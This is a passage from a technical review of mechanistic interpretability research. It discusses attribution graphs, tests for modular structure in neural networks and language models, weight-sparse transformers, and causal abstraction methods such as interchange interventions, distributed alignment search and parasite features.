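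They then multiplied the activations in each group by a factor between −4 and 4. Scaling any group except "state" could change the model's top answer, and suppressing "Texas" made the model answer with the capitals of other states. Changing one neuron in the "say a capital" group was enough to switch the answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas", in a majority of the 50 questions. This supports the two-step explanation rather well, because the model gives the result of the first step when the second fails.

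Arora and colleagues find the match with Haiku striking because they studied a different model and a different kind of part. Some of the match is unsurprising, because the question mentions a capital and a state, and any sensible set of labels will include them. Arora and colleagues also knew Anthropic's groups when they picked their 23 neurons, and they excluded 12 others from their circuits by hand. A few of the labels fit their neurons only loosely. One of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and one of the "say Austin" neurons responds to words ending in "un".

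The interventions are better evidence than the matching labels. In both models, researchers could disturb the state while the model went on naming capitals, which would be hard to explain if it had only memorised pairs of cities. So the agreement makes it more likely that both models go through the state on the way to the answer. But that describes an algorithm, which very different parts can carry out, so the agreement is much weaker evidence of where one group of parts ends and the next begins. Testing those boundaries would require tracing the same model twice, once with neurons and once with a transcoder, and checking whether inhibiting a group in one description silences the matching group in the other.

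### Does the graph explain the computation?

Bushnaq and colleagues argue that explaining an attribution graph is not the same as explaining what the network computes. They think a full explanation would be an algorithm equivalent to the network's own, which someone could run to get the output. Nobody can run an attribution graph without the original model, because the graph records how strongly one node influenced another on a prompt but not the rule that connects them. For example, if nodes A and B are both active, the edge from A to C can look the same whether A always drives C or does so only when B is active. They apply this criticism to their own graphs too, but still consider them useful as a basic picture of how information flows.

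The objection is weaker against Anthropic's graphs before pruning, because each unit follows a known rule. It adds up its inputs and applies a threshold. Researchers can use this rule to work out what should happen if a unit changes, as in the example with the "Austin" unit. But the calculation uses attention weights and error nodes from a run of the original model, and a new prompt requires new ones. Once researchers have pruned the graph and merged its nodes, the calculation is no longer exact even for the old prompt.

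A transcoder also has far more units than the network has neurons, so it may reach the right outputs in a different way from the network. Bushnaq and colleagues give an extreme example, a decomposition with one made-up component for every text, which reproduces each output perfectly but reveals nothing about the network. To exclude such cases, they require that removing any combination of the components a text does not need leaves the output unchanged. Explanations of single texts should then add up to explanations of many. Their own decomposition of the weights meets this standard only partly, because a long enough search for damaging combinations still finds some that change the output drastically.

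Ameisen and colleagues had already said that an attribution graph holds only locally, whereas their goal is a circuit whose units and connections hold for every input. They came closest with addition, where they looked at the fixed weights between units that were active on at least ten of the 10,000 sums. Most of the connections made sense. For example, units for "6 + 9" and "7 + 8" both feed units that promote numbers ending in 5. Weights of this kind are much harder to interpret over ordinary text, because many of the largest ones connect units that are never active together, so those weights never affect the output.

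## Do large networks contain modules?

A supernode groups parts for a single prompt, and a circuit accounts for a single behaviour. If a network also had larger groups that each served a family of tasks, those groups could form a level between circuits and the whole network. Researchers call such groups modules, but they use the word in two ways. Some mean a group whose parts connect strongly to each other and weakly to the rest of the network, which is near decomposability applied to the network's connections. Others mean a group that specialises, mattering for one kind of task but not for the rest.

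The parts of a network can be specialised without being independent, and vice versa. Suppose one set of neurons matters only for arithmetic and another only for questions about physics, but both take nearly all their input from a third set. The first two sets are specialised, but neither works on its own. A network might instead split into two halves with hardly any connections between them, each of which contributes to every kind of task.

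### Measuring separation in the connections

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, looked for modules in the wiring of image classifiers. They treated the neurons as points in a graph and the absolute value of each weight as the strength of the link between two neurons. An algorithm then divided the neurons into k groups, and they scored the result with a measure called the normalised cut, or n-cut:

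n-cut = Σ (weight of the links leaving group i) / (volume of group i)

The volume of a group is the sum, over all its members, of the weights of each member's links. The four water tanks used earlier to explain near decomposability make a convenient example. Each tank has one thick rod of 0.40 and two thin ones of 0.01, a total of 0.42, so the pair A and B has a volume of 0.84. Four thin rods lead out of the pair, with a total weight of 0.04. The same is true of C and D:

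n-cut = 0.04 / 0.84 + 0.04 / 0.84 = 0.095

Dividing by the number of groups gives the average share of a group's link weight that leads outside the group, which here is just under 5 per cent. If we paired A with C and B with D instead, the share would be 98 per cent. If all links had a weight of 0.14, it would be 67 per cent for any pairing.

A low n-cut can also occur by chance when a few links are much stronger than the others. Filan and colleagues therefore shuffled the weights within each layer many times and checked whether the trained network had a lower n-cut than its shuffled copies. The four tanks would fail this test because, if we reassign the six rods at random, one in five arrangements separates into two pairs just as well as the original.

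Small MLPs trained to recognise handwritten digits or clothing usually had lower n-cuts than their shuffles, especially with dropout. So did several large classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs. But mid-sized image networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures, typically did not, unless the training combined dropout with pruning, which removes most of the weights. In an earlier version of the work, *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), only one of ten CIFAR-10 networks had a lower n-cut than all 320 of its shuffles, and five had a higher n-cut than all of theirs. Pruned MLPs with dropout always had lower n-cuts than their shuffles when the algorithm looked for 4, 7 or 10 groups, but no network had a significantly lower n-cut when the algorithm looked for two.

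Even the successes are far from nearly decomposable. In the pruned digit networks trained with dropout, the average n-cut with ten groups was 6.69, against 7.42 for networks with the same weights randomly shuffled. So about 67 per cent of a group's connection weight led outside it, compared with 74 per cent in the shuffled networks. The difference is statistically clear, but the groups are still too connected to study one in isolation.

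### Two additions in one network

The n-cut doesn't measure what the neurons do. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, objected that neurons can simply carry signals for several functions, while the weights between them do the computing. They therefore defined modules by function. They trained a network, froze its weights, and trained a mask that keeps or deletes each weight, with a penalty for keeping too many. When they trained the mask on only one subtask, the remaining weights were the module for that subtask.

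They then asked whether networks use different modules for different functions and whether they reuse one module when the same function comes up twice. In one experiment, a network learned to add or multiply two numbers, depending on a signal. Its modules for the two operations shared fewer weights in the hidden layers than near the input and output, so they were somewhat specialised.

In another experiment, networks had to calculate a + b and c + d, with separate inputs and outputs for the two sums. One adder would have been enough for both sums, but the networks learned a separate adder for each. When Csordás and colleagues deleted all the weights needed for the first sum, a simple feedforward network still got 94 per cent of the second sums right, but only 20 per cent of the first. They suspect that it is hard for a standard network to learn to send data from different places to one shared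 module, because the same weights have to both move and transform the data.

They also found specialised weights in image classifiers. After they deleted the weights used only for the class "airplane", the network tended to label airplanes as birds or ships, which also appear against blue backgrounds. Accuracy on most other classes fell only slightly.

So these networks specialised, but their modules corresponded to where data entered and left rather than to the operation performed. By contrast, GPT-2 Medium uses some attention heads for both names and colours. A head applies the same weights at every token, which may make reuse easier, though larger GPT-2 models reused fewer heads.

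### Forty-six tasks in six language models

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) makes the most ambitious recent claim. Neuroscientists have found that largely separate networks of brain regions support language, formal reasoning, reasoning about other people's minds and reasoning about physical objects. Han and colleagues tested whether language models divide up the same way, using six models of 24 to 123 billion parameters from four families.

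They wrote or adapted 46 tasks and assigned each to one of the four domains. Each task consists of paired problems with different answers:

- Language: whether "the key" or "the keys" comes before the verb
- Formal reasoning: "132 − 129 =" or "130 − 129 ="
- Physical reasoning: whether rough charcoal or a shiny knife blade absorbs the light of a torch
- Social reasoning: how Ali feels after winning or losing a competition

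They gave every MLP neuron a score much like the one Arora and colleagues used for verb agreement (activation difference times slope), calculated only at the last token before the answer. They counted the top 0.1 per cent of neurons, between 1,311 and 2,523 depending on the model, as the task's neurons. They measured overlap between two sets as Li and Subramani did for circuits, dividing the number of neurons in both sets by the number in at least one.

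Pairs of tasks from the same domain overlapped by 12.9 per cent on average, compared with 3.0 per cent for pairs from different domains. The difference was significant in all six models. When an algorithm sorted the tasks into four clusters by overlap alone, the clusters largely matched the four domains, with a score of 0.78 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match.

Han and colleagues also changed neuron values to test whether the neurons for one task, such as addition, affect another, such as predicting the output of a short program. While the model ran on a program, they gave the addition neurons the values they have on the altered version of that program. If those neurons help to distinguish the two versions, the model should make mistakes. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks came from the same domain and 2.5 points when they came from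 different domains. The table gives the results by domain.

| Domain | Tasks | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy loss within domain | Accuracy loss in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Language | 8 | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 |

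The average accuracy loss of 25.9 points is heavily influenced by formal reasoning, which supplies 380 of the 580 ordered pairs of tasks from the same domain. If each domain counted equally, the average would be about 19 points. Some of the formal reasoning tasks are also very similar, such as adding two numbers written as digits and adding two numbers written as words. The evidence is weakest for the social domain, where the difference in accuracy loss was not statistically significant.

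Most neurons in all four sets are in the same middle and late layers, although language neurons also appear in early ones. Han and colleagues think using separate neurons for different kinds of reasoning keeps them from interfering with one another. In the brain, specialisation might instead save energy by keeping most neurons inactive, but training a language model involves no penalty for active neurons.

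### Could shared words explain the overlap?

Tasks from one domain also share words. Social problems mention people and feelings, while physical ones mention objects and materials. Neurons that respond to these words could produce the same pattern without doing any reasoning.

Han and colleagues tested this by clustering the tasks by the similarity of their prompts, measured in four ways. The best measure, which used a model trained to judge sentence similarity, matched the domains with a score of 0.39, half the neurons' score. The input embeddings of one of the six models scored only 0.04. Belonging to the same domain still predicted greater overlap after they controlled for each kind of similarity.

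They then repeated the analysis on GPT-2 small, which represents some of the words' meaning but can't solve most of the problems. It answered both versions of a problem correctly 77 per cent of the time in the language tasks, but at most 9 per cent of the time in the other three domains, where guessing would give 25 per cent. It usually gave the same answer to both versions. The overlap within domains was still 2.7 times as high as across domains, but the effect was much weaker than in the large models and mostly disappeared without the language tasks.

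This makes it unlikely that the test material alone produces the pattern. But the other models are at least 190 times larger than GPT-2 small and differ from it in many other ways, so a large model from an early stage of training would be a better comparison. Another limitation is that the checks on word meaning compare the prompts and not the answers. Han and colleagues scored the neurons just before the answer, and all the arithmetic tasks end in a number. These tasks could therefore share neurons that help to produce number words, even if the model calculates the numbers differently in each task.

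### What does an overlap of 12.9 per cent mean?

Suppose two tasks have 2,000 top neurons each. An overlap of 12.9 per cent means that they share 457 neurons, because 457 / (4,000 − 457) = 0.129. So more than three quarters of each task's top neurons are not among the top neurons of a typical other task in the same domain. A domain is therefore a family of sets that overlap more with one another than with those of other domains, rather than a single set of neurons that all its tasks use.

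Two domains with an overlap of 3.0 per cent share 117 neurons, while two random sets of the same size would share about two. Random sets are too easy a comparison, as they were for attention heads, but the domains clearly also share some neurons.

The cut-off of 0.1 per cent also matters. Han and colleagues tried other cut-offs, repeating the overlap analysis in all six models but the intervention only in Qwen2.5-32B.

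| Share of neurons | Overlap within domains | Overlap across domains | Accuracy loss within domains | Accuracy loss across domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 15.0 | 1.2 |
| 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 18.3 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 29.0 | 6.2 |
| 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 43.0 | 16.6 |

With the top 5 per cent of neurons, the overlap across domains is almost three quarters of the overlap within them. Some of this is due to chance, since larger sets overlap more, but two random sets of 5 per cent would overlap by only about 2.6 per cent. The accuracy losses also show that the additional neurons matter for tasks in several domains. The models seem to have a small number of rather specialised neurons and a much larger number of less specialised ones, with no sharp border between the two.

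Most of the computation that a task needs happens in the other 99.9 per cent of neurons. When Han and colleagues replaced the values of the top 0.1 per cent with zeros or averages in Qwen2.5-32B, accuracy on other tasks in the same domain fell by only 1.5 to 8.5 points. The losses in their main experiment were larger because the inserted values steered the model towards the wrong answer. The top neurons therefore do not carry out formal reasoning on their own.

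Han and colleagues compared matched versions of each problem. Like activation patching, this method misses neurons that do the same thing on both versions, even if all 46 tasks depend on them. It therefore removes much of what the tasks share before measuring how much they share. Han and colleagues also left out attention heads.

### Is a specialised group nearly decomposable?

Han and colleagues measured how strongly neurons affect answers, but to judge near decomposability we would need to know how strongly neurons affect one another, because two sets that share no neurons could still exchange signals constantly.

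Swapping the activations of language neurons lowered scores in the other domains by less than half a point, but this is weak evidence of independence because the swap changes little. Grammar is the same in "132 − 129" and "130 − 129", so these neurons probably have nearly the same values on both. Zeroing the language neurons is a harder test, and it lowered scores in the other domains by only 0.7 points in Qwen2.5-32B, so at least this small set is not essential to reasoning. In one example, Han and colleagues zeroed the top 5 per cent of language neurons and asked the model about rubber bands left in a hot car. It made grammatical mistakes but got the physics right. When they zeroed the physical reasoning neurons instead, it wrote correct sentences with wrong conclusions.

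A direct test of near decomposability would be to change the activity of some neurons in a group and compare the effect on the rest of the group with the combined effect on all neurons outside it. Han and colleagues mention the flow of information between systems as a topic for future work. Their results support specialisation but leave near decomposability open until someone runs such a test.

### Different parts, similar abilities

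Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) tested a broader division, between formal and functional competence, in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* Formal competence means getting the form of language right, as in verb agreement, while functional competence means using language for something else, such as reasoning or recalling facts. The researchers found circuits for five tasks of each kind in five models.

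The formal and functional circuits overlapped little, as expected if the two abilities are separate. But the formal circuits also overlapped little with one another, so there was no common language network. Hanna and colleagues then measured how well a circuit for one task could perform another when the rest of the model was ablated. Both types of circuit did better on other tasks of their own type than on tasks of the other type.

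This partly conflicts with Han and colleagues, who found ten times as much overlap among language tasks as between language and other tasks. But Hanna and colleagues built circuits from attention heads, whole MLPs and the connections between them, while Han and colleagues compared single neurons within the MLPs. Two tasks may depend on the same MLP but on different neurons in it, or on the same neurons through different connections. Whether a model has a language module may therefore depend on the size of the parts researchers start from.

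The second measure also shows that two circuits can have similar abilities without sharing many parts. Their similar abilities are evidence that the tasks need similar computations, but they don't locate a module, since a module has to consist of particular parts.

### Does the hierarchy come from the network or the algorithm?

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, report modules within modules. They recorded how strongly each neuron in three Qwen models (1.5 to 7 billion parameters) responded to varied instructions. An algorithm then sorted neurons and texts into modules at the same time, so that each module's neurons responded strongly to its texts. With ten modules, one was for algorithmic programming and another for writing. With twenty, there were separate modules for debugging and for software and systems, and the writing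 module had split into creative, formal and professional writing. Yu and colleagues call this a function hierarchy.

Any method that divides things into a chosen number of groups will tend to produce smaller groups as that number increases. Take the numbers from 1 to 8. The best division into two groups is 1–4 and 5–8, and the best division into four is 1–2, 3–4, 5–6 and 7–8. The small groups fit inside the large ones, even though the numbers are evenly spaced and have no natural groups. To show that a hierarchy is a property of the network and not a product of the method, researchers would have to find that some numbers of groups fit much better than others, or that the nesting is stronger than in shuffled data.

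Yu and colleagues set K by hand and compared separate runs. They couldn't use their objective to choose K, because it multiplies the strength of the responses by a measure of module size, and modules necessarily shrink as K rises. They also required each neuron to belong to exactly one module, so the lack of overlap is an assumption rather than a finding.

The modules contain information about the texts. In the 7-billion-parameter model, a simple classifier given only the average activity of 15 modules identified a text's category 82 per cent of the time. Using 20 modules didn't improve the result. But modules from K-means, a standard clustering method, reached 79 to 80 per cent, so this result doesn't show that one division is the right one. The hierarchy also consists of kinds, as "dog" is a kind of "animal", and without interventions we can't tell whether the creative-writing neurons are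 a working part of a writing mechanism.

Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*, chose the number of groups more carefully. They clustered the latents of sparse autoencoders, mainly from Gemma 2 2B, by how they respond to different tasks. They called the clusters parcels, after neuroscientists' term for divisions of the cortex. They tried between 10 and 300 parcels and chose 270, which had the highest combined score. But two of the score's three components measure how good and how distinct the parcels' descriptions are, so 270 may be the most convenient number for a reader rather than the number of divisions in the network.

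The interventions are better evidence that the parcels matter. Changing a parcel's activity shifted the model's output in the direction expected from the parcel's description, and suppressing the parcels linked to a capability harmed that capability more than suppressing unrelated parcels did.

NeuroCogMap also has four layers (perception, representation, abstraction and application). These are levels of cognitive complexity inspired by Bloom's taxonomy, a scheme that teachers use to classify learning goals. The researchers first sorted capabilities into the four layers, then looked for evidence to support this sorting. The descriptions of parcels resembled the description of their own layer more than those of the other layers, but this is only a similarity between written descriptions.

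They also trained Pythia models on artificial reasoning problems. Models that spent part of their training on simpler retrieval or recall learned to combine two facts better than models given the same amount of training on the harder problems alone. This is good evidence that the simpler skill helps a model learn the harder one, but it does not show that the trained model uses the simpler skill as a step in the harder one, which a mechanistic level would require.

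### Building the separation in

If ordinary training doesn't produce clear modules, engineers can try to impose them. Filan and colleagues tried this by randomly assigning neurons to ten groups before training and weakening the initial weights between groups. The trained MLPs divided more cleanly into clusters and were just as accurate, but the method was much less effective in convolutional networks, the usual design for images.

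Many large language models are partly divided by design. In a mixture-of-experts model, a layer contains many MLPs, called experts, instead of one, and a small trained router sends each token to a few of them. According to Han and colleagues, engineers adopted this design largely for efficiency, because only the chosen experts have to run. The experts have separate weights, but the design doesn't assign them subjects. The router may divide tokens in any way that helps prediction, so an expert could process punctuation or verbs as easily as mathematics or law. The experts also read from and write to the same residual stream, so later layers can combine their outputs.

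Han and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which AlKhamissi's group induced experts to specialise along the lines of the brain's networks. The model kept its reasoning performance and became easier to interpret and steer. The experiment shows that experts can specialise by subject with little loss of performance, but not that they do so without being trained to.

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) went further and removed most of the connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained small transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained nonzero. They then searched for the smallest circuit that could perform each of 20 simple tasks. On average, these circuits had about one sixteenth as many connections as the circuits in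 an ordinary, dense transformer that predicted code equally well.

One task is to close quoted text with the kind of mark that opened it, single or double. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. In the first layer's MLP, one neuron detects any opening quotation mark and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Later, an attention head uses the first signal as its key, to find the mark, and the second as its value, to copy the type. The neurons and head channels in this mechanism have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses only 9 of them, so it is not isolated. But a person can check all 41 one by one, which is impossible in a dense model.

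Another circuit determines whether a list in the code needs one closing bracket or two. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a second head checks whether the average is high enough. For example, two open brackets would give an average of 0.2 among 10 tokens but only 0.05 among 40. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would fail on long lists. It did, and so did dense models of similar ability. Correctly predicting a new mistake in the complete network is much stronger evidence for a circuit than a high faithfulness score.

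A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights in such models have individually understandable roles, unlike the weights of dense models. It also notes that one weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each. Sparse connections make overlapping circuits easier to understand, but they don't organize them into a hierarchy in which each part belongs to only one larger part.

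Gao and colleagues found that, with the total number of parameters fixed, removing more weights made circuits smaller but predictions worse. Larger models improved this trade-off, but they have not managed to scale beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits readable. They describe sparse models as extremely inefficient to train and run, and unlikely ever to match the best dense ones.

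They have therefore begun to train sparse models to stand in for existing dense models, along with "bridges" that translate between the two models' activations. The results are preliminary. Each bridge is in effect a sparse autoencoder whose latents are the sparse model's activations, so researchers would still have to show that the dense model computes in the same way as the sparse one.

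## When is a higher-level description true of a network, and can several be true at once?

Researchers sometimes explain a network by naming an algorithm instead of a set of parts. For example, the studies of capital cities concluded that two models first find the state and then its capital. This kind of explanation doesn't specify neurons or weights, so we need a way to tell whether a network follows the algorithm or only gives the same answers.

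### Three descriptions of a machine that adds

Marr's three levels of description are a common starting point. In a cash register, the computation is addition, the algorithm might be to add the last decimal digits first and carry, and the implementation could be gears or electronic circuits (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024).

Suppose a neural network outputs the sum of three numbers, x, y and z. Its computation is x + y + z. Its algorithm might add x and y first and then z, or add all three in one step. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, would count the matrix multiplications with the network's weights, and the way the hardware carries them out, as the implementation.

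The algorithm and the weights both describe the whole calculation, from input to output. We can remove a neuron and see what the remaining neurons do, but we can't remove the algorithm and keep the weights. So the weights as a whole are not a mechanistic level below the algorithm. Each description has its own parts. Adding x and y is a step in the algorithm, and a neuron is a part of the network. The two descriptions are connected if their parts correspond, for example if some group of neurons computes "x + y".

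These kinds of level are easy to confuse. Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, treat the amount of detail in a description, the physical scale of the parts and Marr's levels as independent. For example, one can describe an implementation neuron by neuron or circuit by circuit, and neither description is an algorithm. They also complain that many studies find a component that affects a behaviour without saying what operation it performs.

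### Swapping an intermediate sum

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, use the adding network to introduce a test of whether a network implements a given algorithm. Suppose we hypothesize that the network computes x + y at location L and adds z later. Given 1, 2 and 3, the network outputs 6. We run it on 4, 5 and 6 and store the activations at L, then rerun it on 1, 2 and 3 with those activations inserted at L.

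Under the algorithm, the output should be 12, because the intermediate sum changes from 3 to 9 while z remains 3. If L held only x, the output would be 4 + 2 + 3 = 9, and if it held the total, the output would be 15. Geiger and colleagues call this swap an interchange intervention, which is activation patching with an exact prediction of the output.

One correct prediction could be luck, so researchers repeat the swap with many pairs of inputs and calculate the interchange intervention accuracy:

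accuracy = swaps after which the network gives the algorithm's answer / all swaps

With whole numbers from 0 to 9, there are 1,000 possible inputs and a million ordered pairs of them. If L held only x, the hypothesis "x + y" would be right only when both inputs in a pair had the same y, so its accuracy would be 10 per cent.

If the predictions hold for every pair, and a similar test succeeds for the location of z, then the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. More precisely, it is a constructive abstraction, in which each variable of the algorithm has its own group of neurons and no two groups overlap. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) explains that without these groups, we would know that the algorithm and the network respond alike to interventions, but not where the network represents each variable.

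A variable in a higher-level description can correspond to several neurons. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe a small network that checks whether two numbers, a and b, are equal. One neuron computes ReLU(a − b) and another computes ReLU(b − a). Both are zero only if the numbers are equal, so the pair corresponds to the variable "equal", although neither neuron alone shows this. The neurons in the next layer correspond to no variable of the algorithm. An abstraction can leave out parts of the network as long as the variables it keeps behave correctly.

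Geiger, Lu and colleagues also tried the method on language networks. The networks had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the sentences were full of words like "every", "no" and "not". An algorithm that compares matching words, then matching phrases, then whole sentences always gives the right answer. A version of BERT reached 88 per cent accuracy on new examples, and an LSTM, an older type of network, reached 46 per cent. Interchange interventions showed that BERT followed part of the algorithm's structure, but they found no sign of it in the LSTM. To the extent that BERT follows the algorithm, comparing two phrases is part of comparing two sentences and sits one level below it.

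### Searching for the right direction

A network may store a variable along a direction instead of in a separate group of neurons. In an invented network, write s for x + y and let two neurons in the middle layer compute:

h₁ = 0.6s + 0.8z

h₂ = −0.8s + 0.6z

output = 1.4h₁ − 0.2h₂

The output is always s + z, but each neuron mixes s with z. If we rotate the axes, we get one coordinate for each variable:

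u = 0.6h₁ − 0.8h₂ = s

v = 0.8h₁ + 0.6h₂ = z

The table shows what happens when we run the network on 1, 2 and 3 and insert values from the run on 4, 5 and 6. The algorithm predicts 12.

| Value inserted | h₁ | h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2 | −0.6 | 6 |
| h₁ | 10.2 | −0.6 | 14.4 |
| h₂ | 4.2 | −3.6 | 6.6 |
| u | 7.8 | −5.4 | 12 |

Swapping single neurons would wrongly suggest that the network never represents x + y. In a layer with hundreds of neurons, nobody could guess the right rotation, so Geiger's group developed distributed alignment search, a method for learning it. The researchers decide in advance how many rotated coordinates to assign to each variable. A training procedure then swaps these coordinates between inputs, compares the network's output with the algorithm's, and adjusts the rotation to reduce the difference. The network's weights stay fixed. The researchers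 then measure the accuracy on pairs they did not use for training.

### A map that can fit anything

A rotation can find a variable only if the network stores it along straight directions. There is evidence that networks store some information in more complicated ways, and the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require straight directions. Both are reasons to consider allowing curved maps as well.

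Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with no limit on the map, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves the task. The proof concerns interventions that use values from real inputs, which are the kind that researchers make in practice. It rests on five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as texts can.
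- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
- In every layer, some set of activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons in the right order to match the steps of the algorithm.
- The network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, the map can work like a lookup table. Because the activations identify the input exactly, the map can arrange them so that a swap yields whatever answer the algorithm requires. Sutter and colleagues call this an extreme form of overfitting. They think the assumptions are reasonable but admit that some can fail. For example, a network's last step may be unable to produce certain outputs.

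They then tested whether such maps can be learned in practice, starting with a small network that takes two pairs of vectors and checks whether the vectors are equal within both pairs or within neither. With rotations, the accuracy for an algorithm that checks each pair separately was much lower in the third layer than in earlier ones, which suggests that the separate results are hard to find there. With a flexible non-linear map, the accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer, so the apparent location of the variables depended on the map. In an untrained network, the most flexible maps still reached more than 80 per cent, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing.

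Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters on the indirect-object task. Their algorithm has a single intermediate variable, which records whether the two names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. Only the models with 160 and 410 million parameters learned the task, yet non-linear maps reached 100 per cent accuracy in untrained models of every size. These models don't satisfy the theorem's last assumption, so the problem also occurs in cases the proof doesn't cover. An untrained model has no method for finding the indirect object, so the map must have supplied the method.

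*Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposed this framework as a theoretical foundation for mechanistic interpretability. Sutter and colleagues conclude that it is not enough, because the result depends on an assumption about how networks store information. The dilemma in their title is that a linear map may miss a variable the network uses, while a flexible one may find a variable that isn't there.

Philosophers face a similar problem in deciding when a physical system runs a program. According to Geiger, Harding and Icard, an early account held that it does if we can map the system's states onto the program's states so that the transitions agree. Critics replied that this condition is too easy to satisfy, and many philosophers concluded that the mapping needs stricter conditions.

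### Limiting the map

One response is to allow only linear maps. In the largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues tested, the accuracy of linear maps rose as the model learned the task, while an eight-layer non-linear map was nearly perfect from the start. This suggests that linear maps reflect what the model has learned, an intuition that Sutter and colleagues share but say they cannot justify formally. However, a linear map sometimes scored higher than the model, so even linear maps may learn part of the task themselves.

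Another response is to test the map on data it wasn't trained on. When Sutter and colleagues trained the map on one set of names and tested it on another, accuracy was low. We would expect this of a lookup table, which has no entries for new names. Geiger, Harding and Icard also argue that generalisation and prediction are the best context for deciding which maps to allow.

Testing on new material seems the better of the two responses, because it doesn't require us to know in advance how a network stores information. But the new material has to differ enough from the old. The non-linear maps did well on new sentences as long as the names had appeared in training, so an ordinary held-out test would not have revealed the problem.

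### How a straight map can mislead

In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show that restricting the map to straight directions doesn't exclude false results either. They start with a language model that correctly chooses between "is" and "are", then imagine adding a neuron that records whether the subject is male or female. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything.

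Suppose the neuron's value is −3 for "the man" and 3 for "the woman". Both subjects are singular, so both have a value of −1 along the direction for grammatical number, and the model chooses "are" only if that value is positive. We now treat the diagonal between the two directions as one coordinate, and insert its value for "the woman" into the run on "the man". Moving along the diagonal changes both values by the same amount, so each of them rises by 3:

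gender: −3 + 3 = 0

number: −1 + 3 = 2

The model now continues "the man" with "are". The model never uses the subject's gender to choose the verb, but this result makes it look as if it does. Sutter and colleagues call the diagonal a parasite feature because it combines a direction that distinguishes the inputs with an unrelated direction that changes the output.

Even without neurons added for this purpose, real models have directions that distinguish inputs without affecting the behaviour in question. Sutter and colleagues report that distributed alignment search, using linear maps slightly more flexible than rotations, found parasite features in grammatical agreement and two-digit addition tasks.

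In an earlier dispute about a similar problem, Makelov's group warned that an intervention can produce the right output through a direction that is normally inactive. Wu's group replied that there is nothing inherently wrong with intervening on directions the network doesn't use. That reply is less convincing here, because the conclusion about gender and verbs is plainly false.

The example also shows a weakness in the test of relevance from the philosophy of mechanisms. The diagonal changes with the subject's gender, and imposing the same change on it alters the verb, so it passes both halves of the test. The mistake is to treat the diagonal as one part. Ordinary activation patching can expose this mistake. Replacing all the activations at "man" with those at "woman" changes the gender value from −3 to 3 but leaves the number value at −1, so the model still chooses "is". This check works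 only if the prompts differ only in the variable under study. In the adding network, replacing all the activations would change z as well.

### Three algorithms for the same sum

Several algorithms can fit one network even without a misleading map. Suppose three neurons hold x, y and z, and an output neuron adds them. We run this network on 1, 2 and 3, and then insert values from a run on 7, 5 and 4.

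| Hypothesis | Neurons swapped | Algorithm's answer | Network's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| x + y first, then z | x and y | 12 + 3 = 15 | 7 + 5 + 3 = 15 |
| y + z first, then x | y and z | 9 + 1 = 10 | 1 + 5 + 4 = 10 |
| x + z first, then y | x and z | 11 + 2 = 13 | 7 + 2 + 4 = 13 |

All three algorithms pass for every pair of inputs without any rotation, but the network never computes any of the three intermediate sums. In statistical terms, the algorithm is not identifiable, meaning that more than one algorithm fits the evidence.

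We could add the stricter condition that the neurons for "x + y" must be in the same state whenever x + y is the same. The three neurons fail this condition, because 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 put them in different states. This rules out all three algorithms and leaves the simpler description that the network adds three numbers in one step. The network with the rotated coordinate u meets the condition, because u is 5 in both cases. However, a trained network would rarely meet it exactly, so researchers would have to decide how much deviation to accept.

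According to Sutter, Minder and colleagues, Méloux's group showed in 2025 that many algorithms can align with the same neural network. A network can also have several equally faithful circuits, such as {P, Q} and {P, R} in the earlier example where head P needs either Q or R.

In a tiny network, we can list every candidate circuit or algorithm and count how many fit. But GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which gives about 2 × 10⁴³ possible sets of heads, too many to check. Researchers who find a circuit or algorithm that fits a large model have usually not shown that it is the only one.

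Rival algorithms are easier to tell apart when they would make different mistakes. The sparse model that matched brackets failed on long lists, as expected if it averages the "open bracket" signal. A model that counted brackets exactly would not have failed there. The three orders of addition can't be told apart this way, because they give the same answer for every input.

### Variables that predict their own future

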